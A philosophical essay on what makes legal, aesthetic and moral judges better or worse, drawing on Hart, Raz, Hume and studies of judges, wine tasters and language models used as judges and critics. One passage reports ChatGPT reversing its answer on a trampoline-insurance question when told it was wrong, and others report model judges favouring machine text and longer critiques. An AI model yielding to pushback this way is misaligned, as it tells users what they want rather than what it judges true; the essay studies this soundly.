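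Leiter could be right that experienced judges are mistaken about the nature of their own practice, since people can be very good at something and still misunderstand it, as a champion runner may have mistaken views about muscles. The charge that judges aren't candid is more worrying, because one could make it about any argument one found inconvenient. There is some evidence for it, though, from an experiment that Leiter was not discussing. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn 2016) found that a defendant's likeability affected how real judges decided an appeal, yet the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned likeability. This doesn't show that the judges knew what had influenced them.

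On Leiter's account, legal experts can still know a good deal about cases like Elmer's. A lawyer who told the daughters in 1888 that the law was unsettled would, on his view, have been right about something that two distinguished judges would soon get wrong. But the daughters wanted to know whether to sue. To help them, she also had to know which arguments New York judges took seriously, how much weight those judges usually gave to old maxims about wrongdoing, and what it would cost to lose. All of these are matters of fact. The denier in the ten-claim example can only say that there are no duties, but the lawyer can say where the law is unsettled and advise her clients on what to do about it.

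### Advice without belief

Raz noticed that a legal expert doesn't have to belong to the practice she is an expert in. In *The Authority of Law* (1979) he imagines an Orthodox Jew who doesn't know his own religious law very well and asks a Catholic friend, an expert in rabbinical law, for advice. When he asks "What should I do?", both understand that he is asking about his religion and not his friend's. The friend tells him what he should do, and both know that this is not what the friend thinks he really ought to do.

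Raz calls what the Catholic says a detached statement, a statement of what should be done from a point of view that the speaker need not share. In another example, Raz is at dinner with a vegetarian and says "You shouldn't eat that, it has meat in it", although he sees nothing wrong with eating meat. Lawyers often talk this way. An anarchist could teach tax law and give excellent advice on it without believing that anybody ought to pay tax.

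The Catholic's advice can be correct because its correctness doesn't depend on him. Suppose the question is whether his friend may put milk in his coffee straight after a roast beef dinner. The answer depends on the rabbinical rules about having milk after meat. The Catholic and a believing rabbi can look up the same texts, and if the rabbi misremembers them and the Catholic doesn't, the Catholic is right. Detached advice also differs from a report of what Orthodox Jews believe, since most of them could have forgotten the rule.

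Some philosophers find something unstable in the idea of a detached statement. Luís Duarte d'Almeida argues in *Legal Statements and Normative Language* (2011) that the idea can't be made to work, and that the problem Raz wanted it to solve isn't a real one. One can put the difficulty as a dilemma. If the Catholic means that his friend *should* wait before drinking the coffee, he has committed himself to something he doesn't believe. If he means only that rabbinical law requires a wait, he has described a set of rules, as a historian might, and there is no need for a third kind of statement.

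If the dilemma is sound, it seems to count more against Raz's account of "should" than against the Catholic's expertise. On the first alternative, the Catholic is insincere every time he helps his friend, which is hard to believe when neither of them is deceived. On the second, his advice is a plain description, but it is still true and useful.

Another worry is that detached advice depends on other people's commitment. The Catholic can speak from the Orthodox point of view only because some people hold it or once did. That seems right, though a scholar of Roman law can do the same for a system that no court now applies. The dependence is more serious for a legal system in force, because Hart's rule of recognition exists only as long as officials use it as their own standard. They can't *all* be merely describing what someone else accepts, but they can, as we saw, accept the rule for reasons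 that have nothing to do with morality.

Detached advice is harder to give when it is unclear how a rule applies. The Torah forbids Jews to kindle fire on the Sabbath. When houses got electric light, rabbis had to decide whether pressing a switch counted, and they gave different reasons for forbidding it. One influential view was that closing a circuit is a kind of building, which is also forbidden. A Catholic expert of the time could have listed the arguments and guessed which would prevail. But to settle the question as a rabbi does, he would have had to weigh the various purposes of the Sabbath on behalf of people to whom they mattered a great deal. Perhaps he could have done this as well as a rabbi by imagining himself in their place, but his friend might reasonably prefer to ask someone who had something to lose by a bad decision.

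### Language models hear an appeal

Recent experiments have tested machines as judges. The best known reuses a simulated appeal by a man convicted of war crimes, which Spamann and Klöhn gave to 31 US federal judges. They varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether a precedent, which they describe as weak, supported the decision under appeal. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants, though the judges did not mention that the defendant had influenced them.

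The case had four versions, so only about eight judges saw each one. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making (2024)* reports the opposite result for 91 students from elite law schools who took the same test. The students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the appeal to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Like the students, it was strongly affected by the precedent but not by sympathy. They tried various instructions to make it decide more like the judges, with little success. Tech.co's *Study*, a trade-press report, says that GPT kept to the law in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%. Its claim that sympathy swayed the judges 65% of the time can't be quite right, because each judge saw only one version of the defendant, so the experiment could only compare groups.

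Posner and Saran say that the machine followed the law more accurately than the judges did, and ask whether this made it a better judge or a worse one. They point out that its decisions resembled those of students whom most people would not want as judges. They think the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old questions in the philosophy of law.

Hart's distinction helps a little here. In the core, a good judge follows the law accurately, and a judge who lets off a defendant for being charming has gone wrong. But a case with a weak precedent is at least partly in the penumbra, where giving the precedent little weight needn't be an error. So the result can't show that the model got the law right where the judges got it wrong. The effect of sympathy is more embarrassing for the judges, if it is real. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61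 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide a case about a car accident. They found no effect of sympathy, and at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, tested 299 judges in seven countries and found no effect of precedent.

Posner has since tested models on a question of which state's law applies to a dispute. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a lecture he gave in April 2026, human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. The study counted any departure from the law as an error, although it noted that a judge applying a flexible standard may only be using the discretion it allows. Posner doubts that models will replace judges, partly because the arguments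 a model gives may not be what produced its decision. The experiment with the likeable defendant suggests this could be true of judges too. Posner also said he would rather have a person decide cases so close that the decision amounts to a coin toss, because people can then dispute the result.

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested the main finding from the war crimes appeal on a much larger scale, though they did not repeat the appeal itself. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice, while people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider how sympathetic a litigant was, or to predict what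 a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's, which Katz and Zamir regard as mostly a virtue.

This looks like skill in the core without the hostess's ability to weigh considerations against each other. The problem may lie in the instructions as much as in the models, since a model that can apply the law or pursue justice when asked for either has half of what it needs. All these models are older than the strongest current ones.

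Others have asked chatbots about cases in the penumbra. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked one whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy covers putting in an in-ground trampoline, and found the answer helpful. Contributors to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, put the same question to ChatGPT, which said that it can. When they told ChatGPT this was incorrect and asked again, it said that it typically doesn't. *Not ready for the bench (2025)* describes a larger test by Choi, who produced 2,000 paraphrases of each of five questions about meaning and found that the models' answers were unreliable, changing with the wording. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that a judge who consults a model about ordinary meaning still exercises discretion, because she has to choose how to ask and what to count as an answer.

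Disagreement among models is sometimes informative. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them (2026)* compares nine versions of EU provisions that language models translated into formal logic. The models split evenly over whether Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids the police to use a system that sorts people by race from biometric data. Legal commentators are also divided on this. If Hart is right, a model that gave a confident answer here would describe the law less accurately than one that reported the disagreement.

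How well a model seems to do also depends on who is marking. When models sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, examiners from the Board found "cardinal errors", and one said of a judgment that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad (2025)*, the models averaged 72% for factual correctness and under 40% for legal reasoning. But when Salinas et al. (2026) asked 16 American law professors to compare anonymous answers to students' questions about contract law, the professors preferred the language models' answers to their colleagues' about three times out of four. Both results may be right, since the professors were judging short explanations and the Polish examiners whole legal arguments.

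### Ninety years of invalid statutes

Manitoba came close to a case in which every lawyer in a place was wrong about its law. The founding statute of 1870 required the province's laws to appear in both English and French. From 1890 the legislature passed them in English only, and officials applied them for about ninety years. In 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada held that all the English-only laws were invalid, but kept them in force for as long as the province needed to translate them.

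Hart's account allows for this, even though it makes law depend on what officials accept. Manitoba's officials had treated these laws as valid, but they also accepted the constitution as the highest law, so they were misapplying a test that they themselves used, much as chess experts had misjudged the ending with two bishops. The officials of a whole country can't all be wrong for long about the rule of recognition, though. If Canadian judges had stopped treating the constitution as supreme, and everyone had gone along with them, it would no longer have been supreme.

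In clear cases, the right answer to a legal question depends on convention and on ordinary facts, such as whether a car's wheels stopped turning. In borderline cases, Hart thinks nothing settles the answer until a judge decides, while Dworkin thinks the morally best reading of past decisions settles it.

We can check a lawyer's judgment about core cases against the statute book, and her predictions against what the courts go on to do. The second test is imperfect because a court, like Hart's scorer, can be wrong, and she may have correctly predicted its mistake. Where the law is unsettled, we have to rely on other lawyers' opinions of her reasoning, which can mislead us if they all admire the same bad habits.

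A stop sign applies to a driver even if he thinks traffic law is nonsense, but it is less clear whether he has a reason to obey it. The fine gives him one if anybody is watching, and so do other cars. At an empty crossroads with nobody watching, he has neither reason, and his passenger can tell him with complete confidence what the law requires but not why he should care.

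## What makes one judge of art or wine better than another?

The woman at the wine tasting noticed that the expensive wine's flavour vanished almost at once, but unlike the lawyer in the car, who could show the driver a statute, she had no written rule to cite. The other guests tasted again and agreed with her. If they had still preferred the expensive wine, it is hard to say how she could have proved them wrong, or whether they would have been wrong at all.

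In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume tried to explain how some people can have better taste than others even though beauty depends on feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he wrote the essay in a hurry to fill out a book that had become too slim after he withdrew two other essays. Over the next twenty years he made nearly two hundred small corrections but never changed the argument.

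### Beauty and feeling

Hume starts with an argument that no taste is better than any other. If a thousand people hold different opinions about the same thing, only one can be right, because opinions refer to something beyond themselves. Feelings don't, so if a thousand people feel differently about a poem, none of them is mistaken.

Hume agrees that beauty is not a quality in the poem, but he points out that nobody really treats all tastes as equal. If someone ranked John Ogilby, a poet now better known for his road maps, as Milton's equal, we would find this as absurd as thinking a molehill as high as the mountain on Tenerife. We say that tastes are equal only when the works are close in merit.

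Hume thinks human beings are alike enough for some qualities to please them and others to displease them. The rules of art are general observations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages. They come from experience, so experience can overturn them. Critics in Hume's day complained that the Italian poet Ariosto kept interrupting his own stories. Hume thinks readers enjoy Ariosto for other reasons, such as his clarity and inventiveness, but adds that if they did enjoy the interruptions, the interruptions could not be faults.

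One person's feeling on one occasion may still be a poor guide. A fever can distort a man's sense of taste, and distraction can make a reader bored by a good book. We say a thing's true colour is the one a healthy eye sees in daylight, even if we believe that colour exists only in the mind. Hume wants to define beauty similarly, by what pleases people whose faculties are in good order, which makes it a response-dependent fact. He also considers whether a work keeps pleasing people over time. A bad poet may be fashionable because he has powerful friends, but Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later.

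### The key in the barrel

People who are healthy and paying attention still differ in how much they notice. Hume illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel that is supposed to be excellent. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

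Hume calls this ability **delicacy**, the first of five traits that make someone a true judge. The other four support it. **Practice** matters because a first reading produces a "flutter or hurry of thought", and a person who returns to a work begins to see how its parts fit together. **Comparison** is necessary because even a crude painting has some bright colours, which will delight anyone who has seen nothing better. A judge must also be **free from prejudice**, which means forgetting that the author is her friend or rival and imagining herself in the audience he wrote for. **Good sense** helps her do this, and lets her follow an argument or a plot and see whether a work achieves its purpose.

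Few people have all five traits. Hume says that the "joint verdict" of those who do is the true standard of taste and beauty.

Hume admits that the question of where to find good judges of art is embarrassing. But he thinks that whether someone is a good judge is a question of fact. People may disagree about whether a critic is prejudiced, but they can argue about it with evidence, as they do about other facts. He also thinks that verdicts on poetry last better than theories do. Readers had given up Aristotle's philosophy for Descartes's, and he expected them to give up Descartes's in turn, but they still admired Virgil.

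### Blameless differences and bad morals

Hume thinks that some disagreements between good judges can't be settled and are nobody's fault. One source is temperament. A man may like the love poet Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. A critic would be wrong to condemn every kind of writing except his favourite, but having a favourite is as innocent as choosing a friend. The other source is the customs of one's time and country. Hume's contemporaries found it hard to enjoy scenes of princesses fetching water from the spring, though an educated reader could make allowances.

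Hume makes allowances for outdated customs, such as the ruffs in our ancestors' portraits, but not for morals. If a poet describes cruelty without disapproval, Hume counts this as a real flaw in the poem, and he finds such flaws even in Homer. He can excuse the poet, who shared the views of his time, but he can't enjoy the work. Readers can easily go along with a mistaken theory about the heavens for the length of a poem, but approving of what they have always hated takes a "very violent effort", and Hume thinks that someone confident of his moral standard is right not to try. He also forgives false religious beliefs unless they turn into bigotry, as he thinks they do in two French tragedies, *Polyeucte* and *Athalie*.

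This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, because Hume has just told the critic to put himself in the place of the original audience and now declines to do so himself. According to the encyclopedia, on Hume's theory we can't switch off our moral feelings when we read about human actions, so these feelings inevitably affect our verdict. That explains a reader's reaction but doesn't show that his morals are better than Homer's. Hume himself contemptuously accuses the Koran of praising treachery and cruelty, but he cites no passage. This suggests how easily a critic can mistake a prejudice for a moral standard.

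Hume is more cautious about general moral agreement. Writers everywhere praise justice and condemn cruelty, but he thinks this is partly because "justice" is a word of praise and "cruelty" a word of blame. Writers agree less when they describe particular heroes. Homer's Ulysses tells lies for pleasure, while in a French epic by Fénelon, Ulysses's son risks his life to avoid telling one. Hume sees the same pattern in taste, where everyone praises elegance but people disagree about which books are elegant.

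### Is the account circular?

Hume seems to say that good works are the ones true judges approve of. If we could recognise true judges only by their approval of good works, this would be circular. The encyclopedia reports that earlier commentators often made this complaint, but that since a 1967 article by Peter Kivy many have thought Hume avoids the circle and faces a regress instead. He avoids the circle because we can check whether a critic has read widely, or has a personal tie to the author, without knowing which books are good. The regress arises because a critic can read widely and still read only bad novels. To know that she has made the *right* comparisons, we seem to need another good judge, and then a third to confirm that the second is good.

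The best way to identify good critics is to start from works that have pleased people for centuries in different countries. We can identify these works from history, without first deciding which critics have good taste. We can then use them to test critics, much as we might mark a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water and then trust it at other temperatures. A critic who can't see that Milton is a better poet than Ogilby isn't worth consulting about a new novel.

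Lasting popularity can be used to test critics only if it doesn't itself depend on them, and to some extent it does. Teachers choose which poems children read, and copyists chose which ancient ones survived. Hume thought that prejudice could not keep a bad work popular for ever. He may be right, but one of his own examples shows that correcting a prejudice can take longer than a critic's lifetime. He thought it as absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison as to rank Ogilby with Milton. Today *The Pilgrim's Progress* has far more readers than Addison's essays, and preferring it no longer seems absurd.

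Some scholars think Hume's real standard is the rules of art, not the verdict of the judges. This would avoid the regress, but Hume never gives a clear example of such a rule. The encyclopedia mentions three that Timothy Costelloe has extracted from Hume's remarks on poetry: that a work should be plausible, that its ideas should be coherent, and that simplicity is better than too much ornament. These are too vague to settle many disputes.

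### Is a rule of art like a key?

When the drinkers found the key, the kinsmen had proof that didn't depend on anyone's taste. Hume says that showing a bad critic a rule of art, supported by examples, has the same effect. *Hume and the Standard of Taste* objects that the kinsmen are a minority whom the majority laughs at, whereas in Hume's application the majority uses an accepted rule to correct a lone critic. It also notes that Hume changed the story. In Cervantes nobody ridicules the kinsmen, and one of them only sniffs the wine.

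Hume has a partial reply, because we can correct a bad critic without asking him to defer to the majority. Suppose a reader winces at a single couplet in which the poet chose a silly word for the rhyme, but praises a long poem full of such couplets. We can show him the couplets one at a time. He dislikes each of them, so he has to admit that he missed something when he read the whole poem. This shows that he lacks delicacy, using only his own responses as evidence.

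But the key shows only that there was iron and leather in the barrel, not that wine is worse for tasting of them. Some drinkers enjoy a hint of leather. Each kinsman also missed what the other had tasted. And noticing more can make someone a worse guide for other people. Those who have unusually many taste buds, for example, find some foods bitter that most people enjoy. Hume grants that a very delicate palate can be a nuisance to a man and his friends, though he thinks a delicate taste for wit or beauty is always desirable.

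### Does the verdict make a work good?

If all the true judges praise a play, they might be recognizing that it is good, or their praise might be what makes it good. In the second case they would have nothing to get right, like the scorer in the game of scorer's discretion.

Hume's story favours the first answer. He says that if nobody had emptied the barrel, the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate, only harder to prove. He also says that certain qualities in objects are "fitted by nature" to produce certain feelings. On this reading, the judges' verdict is fallible evidence that the play has such qualities. What the judges detect still depends on people, because if human beings had been built differently, other plays would have pleased them.

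According to the encyclopedia, Hume thinks verdicts of taste are feelings and so are neither true nor false, and even the worst critic says nothing false when he prefers the worse book. Philippa Foot, objecting in 1966 to Hume's similar view of morals, thought it contradictory to say this and also to say that some people have better taste. One can reply that a feeling may be better informed or more stable than another without being true. But the related claim that a work would please people who were calm, attentive and experienced is true or false. Whether or not Hume meant this by "beautiful", a critic can know more about it than most people do, and so count as an expert by Goldman's definition.

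Scholars also disagree about whether true judges are real people. If they are ideal figures who never go wrong, their verdict is a reliable standard, but we can't consult them. Real critics can give us advice, but they have blind spots and sometimes disagree.

### Why care what better judges like?

Suppose Tom loves thrillers and finds *Middlemarch* dull, but experienced critics tell him it is much better than his thrillers. He may believe them and still wonder why he should swap something he enjoys for something that people unlike him enjoy. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson thinks this is the real problem raised by Hume's standard.

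One answer treats critics' preferences as predictions of what other people will enjoy. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste*, an essay on a personal website that builds on Levinson's work, argues that people want a standard of taste so they can tell which works will please them most. Critics who have read both *Middlemarch* and easier books report that *Middlemarch* is more rewarding once one can follow it. That gives a reader who prefers the easier books some reason to think he is missing something.

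How strong the reason is depends on Tom. He may need years to learn to enjoy such books, and perhaps the people who became critics were always going to like them. Hume says that inferior work "gives pain" to a person used to the best, so Tom might also stop enjoying his thrillers. A critic who no longer enjoys thrillers isn't well placed to tell him whether the gain would outweigh the loss.

In *Artistic Worth and Personal Taste*, Levinson raises a different worry. If everyone tried to become an ideal critic, and ideal critics agree, everyone would end up with the same favourites, though most of us value having a taste of our own. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* argues that Levinson's solutions fail and that the problem may not be genuine. Hume's essay supports at least the second claim, because his true judges keep their own favourites but share the ability to see merit in books they don't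 love.

### Professional tasters and the same bottle

Wine competitions can show whether real judges have anything like the kinsmen's delicacy. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) studied the judges at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four experts tasted a series of 30 wines without knowing that three of the glasses came from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year.

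About 10% of the judges scored all three glasses in the same medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine a bronze and a gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than wines they liked. Hodgson, a retired professor, told the Los Angeles Times that consumers should have "a healthy skepticism" about medals (*Wine judges are rather unsteady, study finds*, 2009). The fair's officials began to consider changes.

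A later paper, *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, turned this into an exam that judges pass by giving similar awards to identical wines. The paper uses several definitions of "similar", some stricter than others, and calculates the chance of passing each version by luck. Few judges at a major competition passed, and many who failed had long careers in the wine industry. The paper's conclusion expresses doubt that experts can do this consistently.

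These results suggest that medals are a poor guide to wine, but they do less damage to Hume's theory. He thought that good judges were rare, and that judging takes calm, repeated attention, which nobody can give to a wine near the end of a series of thirty. The results count more strongly against his belief that practice improves taste, at least if a career in wine counts as practice. It would help to know whether the consistent judges stay consistent from year to year, because 10% of a group of seventy is only seven people, and some of them may have been lucky.

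Consistency is only part of what we want from a judge. Someone who gives every wine a silver medal would pass any test of consistency without tasting anything. We would also need to test whether judges can detect differences, such as by adding a little iron to some of the glasses and seeing who notices.

### Taking a critic's word

If a friend tells you that a film is beautiful, you might go and see it because she said so. But it would be odd to tell someone else "It's a beautiful film" and then add that you haven't seen it. If she had told you that it lasted three hours, you could simply repeat that. This difference reflects what the philosopher Richard Wollheim called the acquaintance principle, which holds that judgments of aesthetic value have to rest on first-hand experience and that people can hardly ever pass them on to one another.

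Hume's theory would explain the principle that we must experience something ourselves to judge its beauty. On his view, as the encyclopedia puts it, we judge a sunset beautiful by seeing it and being pleased, not by inference. We can't infer beauty from a rule either, because a poor sonnet may have the same form as a fine one. If judging a film beautiful consists partly in enjoying it, then a friend can lead you to believe that it is beautiful, but you can't make that judgment until you have enjoyed it yourself.

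It is less clear whether you can *know* from her that the film is beautiful. On a strict view you can't, while on a milder view you can, but stating it as your own opinion misleads people into thinking you have seen the film. The milder view seems more plausible to me. No painting by Apelles, the most famous painter of ancient Greece, has survived, yet it is reasonable to believe that his pictures were beautiful because so many people who saw them said they were. We would naturally say that they *must* have been beautiful, which shows that we are relying on what other people saw.

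Besides giving verdicts, a critic can help other people notice what they would have missed. Hume observes that many people have only a faint sense of beauty when left to themselves, but can enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out. Similarly, the woman at the wine tasting told the other guests what to pay attention to, and they had to trust her only enough to take another sip and taste it for themselves.

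### Language models as critics

People now use language models to grade stories, pictures and songs, and researchers check the models against human judges. One measure is how often a model prefers the text that people preferred, where guessing would score 50%. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 models on pairs of texts, and they averaged 53.9%. The best reached 68.7% on the English pairs. A small model trained to predict preferences reached 81.8%. Models that were better at reasoning were no better at matching people's preferences.

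According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of these pairs, eleven professional evaluators spent eight hours learning to apply shared criteria and then scored texts from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. A pair went into the test only if at least two of the three people who scored it agreed on the better text and the scores were at least a point apart. So the models did little better than chance on pairs where people saw a fairly clear difference.

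Models also seem to favor writing by models. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human readers gave stories by people 3.32 for effectiveness and stories by models 3.48, a difference that could easily be chance. The model that judged the same stories gave the human ones 4.61 and the machine-written ones a perfect 5 every time. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested two much newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on sections of academic papers. They preferred a model's version to the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the set-up. When the researchers tuned the scoring criteria on examples of good human writing, the preference reversed, even on papers they had not used for tuning. This is encouraging, but the new criteria may partly reward writing for looking human rather than for being good.

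Agreement between language models and human readers depends on which qualities they rate. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings closely matched the average of two human readers for originality, fluency, flexibility and elaboration. *CLIN* (2026), another study of Persian literary writing, also covered emotion and attractiveness, and there none of the models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed well with people.

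### What critics can put into words

Hume's two candidates for the standard, the rules and the judges, have a rough counterpart in recent work at Stanford. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts that editors, prize juries and ordinary readers had accepted, rewarded, rejected or ignored. In one approach, they tried to predict these choices using only criteria that a program could check or that someone could state in words, such as whether a story wastes words. In the other, they also trained a model directly on the texts and the choices.

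In fields such as journalism and law, the stated criteria captured at least 85% of the preference that people shared. In humour, fiction and peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%. The share they missed tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgment. Spangher and colleagues say they ruled out several other explanations for this remainder, but they don't claim that it is tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people share but can't state. The result still fits Hume's view that a critic learns from practice and comparison as well as from rules.

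Some of the same researchers studied single concepts in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026). They had one model label texts according to a description of a concept, and a second model guess the description from the labels. The second model could recover concepts such as a joke's ending with a surprise, but not others, such as "comic voice", and even larger models seemed unlikely to recover those. Yet people agreed moderately or strongly about 76% of the concepts that the models had trouble with. So people share at least some understanding of comedy that a model cannot yet get from a written description.

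### Pictures and songs

For pictures, researchers often compare rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau, which is based on how often two judges put each pair of works in the same order. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, –1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. *Local Brushstroke Quality Assessment via Vision-Language Feedback* (2026) had models assess 45 works of brush writing and found no model whose ranking had a statistically significant correlation with the experts', though a sample that small could have missed weak agreement. The models did worst on hooked strokes, where a judge has to work out from the flat mark how the brush moved. *PixelBench* (2026) uses the same statistic to compare GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, with people ranking pixel art. The model is shown one picture at a time, so it can compare each picture only with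 what it has already learned.

Judges can also agree closely for the wrong reasons. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) had models judge whether a photographer would find a human's critique or a model's more useful. When the researchers shortened the model's critiques, all four judges chose them less often, by 18.8 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.8 for Claude Opus 5, so the judges had partly been rewarding length. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (2026) describes a check for music judges, in which researchers swap a clip for another made from the same instructions and see whether the judge's score follows the clip it was given.

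All these measures share a problem. If the kinsmen had been scored by their agreement with the other drinkers, they would have come last. Agreement with the average person is a reasonable target for a model that recommends films, but it can't reveal a critic who has noticed something that everybody else missed. That requires a check more like emptying the barrel. *MuseCritic* (2026) comes a little closer. Eight music experts listened to songs alongside critiques written by Gemini 3 Pro and checked whether the claims matched what they could hear. If either of a critique's two reviewers rejected it, Gemini had to rewrite it. A model trained on the accepted critiques then wrote its own, and experts approved most of them. This shows that a model can point to things that are really in a song. A harder test is whether it can point to things that experienced listeners had missed and then enjoy hearing.

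### The four questions

The right judgment of a wine or a novel depends partly on what is in it and partly on how attentive, experienced and unprejudiced people respond to it. Where such people disagree only because one is twenty and another is fifty, there is no single right judgment.

All the critics of a period can be wrong because they share a prejudice, as Hume's contemporaries probably did about Bunyan. Hume trusted later readers to correct them. But it makes little sense to call a poem beautiful if nobody would ever enjoy it under any conditions, whereas a chess move can be the best in a position even if no player would ever find it.

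We can tell better judges from worse ones by checking whether they judge the same wine the same way twice, or whether they detect what we know is there. We can also see whether other people notice something once a critic has pointed it out. None of these tests is as quick or decisive as playing out a chess position, and a judge's skill at detection is little evidence that we should like what the judge likes.

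Nobody has to care what good critics think. Hume says that the bad critic must conclude that the fault lies in himself, and perhaps he must if he claimed to be a good critic, but Tom never claimed that. If Tom wants to get more out of novels, the critics' advice gives him a reason to try *Middlemarch* again. If he is happy with his thrillers, they can tell him what he is missing, but they can't show that he has done anything wrong.

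## Which of the four models fits moral judgment if error theory is true?

Priya's manager made a mistake and is about to blame a junior colleague for it at a meeting. Priya could correct him, but she would have to repeat something she heard in confidence, and she might lose her promotion. She asks for advice from an old friend who has sat through many such meetings. He helps her see that she is worrying too much about keeping the confidence and too little about the colleague.

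Lillehammer, in *A Distinction Without a Difference?*, uses a similar example against moral error theory. He thinks any theory of morality has to accept that people are sometimes unsure what they morally ought to do, and that others can sometimes give them good advice. Priya's friend may know more than she does about promotions, but he may also have a better sense of how loyalty compares with honesty, which is a moral matter. If all moral claims are untrue, so is the claim that his advice is morally better than advice to join in the blaming. Lillehammer can make this argument without knowing whether Priya should speak up, because it requires only that some people are better than others at helping her decide.

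Lillehammer argues against universal error theory, on which no moral claim is true. A local error theory rejects only some moral claims. Dines (2023), in *Ethics Without Errors*, gives the example of a utilitarian who thinks that nobody has moral rights but that some actions are still right. Lillehammer is willing to take local theories seriously, including those that reject only duties that hold regardless of what anyone wants. Dines also rejects the universal theory, because he thinks we can't do without ethical thinking in practice.

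### Good by what standard?

An error theorist can reply that the friend's advice is good by a non-moral standard. Lillehammer is right that Priya's self-interest is a poor candidate, because she isn't only asking about her career. But she also cares about honesty and her colleague, and the advice may be good because it shows her what those commitments require. Lillehammer himself says that advice depends on background of this kind, and compares it to choosing vegetables on the way home from work. There may be no ultimate reason to buy one kind rather than another, but someone who knows what she is cooking can still choose well or badly.

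The error theorist may then say that advice with so much background isn't really moral, because a moral claim is about what people ought to do regardless of their commitments. Lillehammer answers that the theory then doesn't cover much of what people call moral advice. Whether he is right depends on what Priya's friend means by "You ought to speak up", the question that divided Joyce from Foot.

Joyce proposes that we keep using moral language as a useful fiction. It would be true in the moral story that Priya should speak up, as it is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories that Holmes lives on Baker Street. Lillehammer objects that some people really are bad at Scrabble, even though people adopted its rules. That is true, but error theorists already accept facts about games, so the example helps Lillehammer only if moral judgment is enough like Scrabble.

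Fictions also have limited influence on what people do. Lutz, in *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory*, points out that even the keenest Holmes fan won't run to Baker Street to warn Holmes about Moriarty. If a moral fiction stops a man from stealing when he otherwise would, he is acting on something he believes to be false. Someone who would never commit murder is unlikely to think of that refusal as playing along with a story.

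Lutz compares several other policies for error theorists. Olson recommends keeping our moral beliefs in everyday life and remembering in the seminar room that they are false, which Lutz regards as a kind of doublethink. Others would give up moral language as chemists gave up talking about phlogiston, which would make it awkward to reply when a friend watching the news says that a murderer is awful. Lutz prefers to keep the words and change what we mean by them. An error theorist could use "wrong" for whatever the norms of her culture forbid, which is close to the etiquette model, or for whatever she disapproves of, which is closer to taste.

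Lillehammer would call an error theory "toothless" if it left all our good advice in place. That may not trouble an error theorist who never wanted to attack good advice, but she still has to explain what makes Priya's friend a better adviser than other people.

### What a model has to reproduce

Moral judgment involves more than ranking advisers. People also criticise their whole society, as opponents of slavery did in places where almost everyone accepted it. People with different moral standards argue with one another and think they disagree. We also judge people who reject morality altogether. Finlay mentions the murderer Charles Manson, whose crimes we call wrong even if we think he cared nothing about moral standards.

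If error theory is true, no model can give Charles Manson a moral reason that applies regardless of what he wants. At most, a model can explain why people still judge him and how much force their judgments have.

| Model | Better and worse judges | Criticism of one's whole society | Disagreement between people with different standards | A claim on those who reject the practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
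| Etiquette | Yes: some people know better what others expect | Hardly, since lasting shared expectations are the standard | No: each side can be right about its own customs | The rule applies, but gives a reason only to those who care |
| Games | Yes, once there is an aim | Yes about the means, no about the aim | Only if they share an aim | None on those who aren't playing |
| Law | Yes, most clearly in core cases | Yes, by principles the society already accepts | Only if they accept the same sources | The rule applies and officials can enforce it |
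| Taste | Yes, but they are hard to identify | Yes, if better-informed people would respond differently | Yes, if one side has missed something | None, though others may still condemn them |

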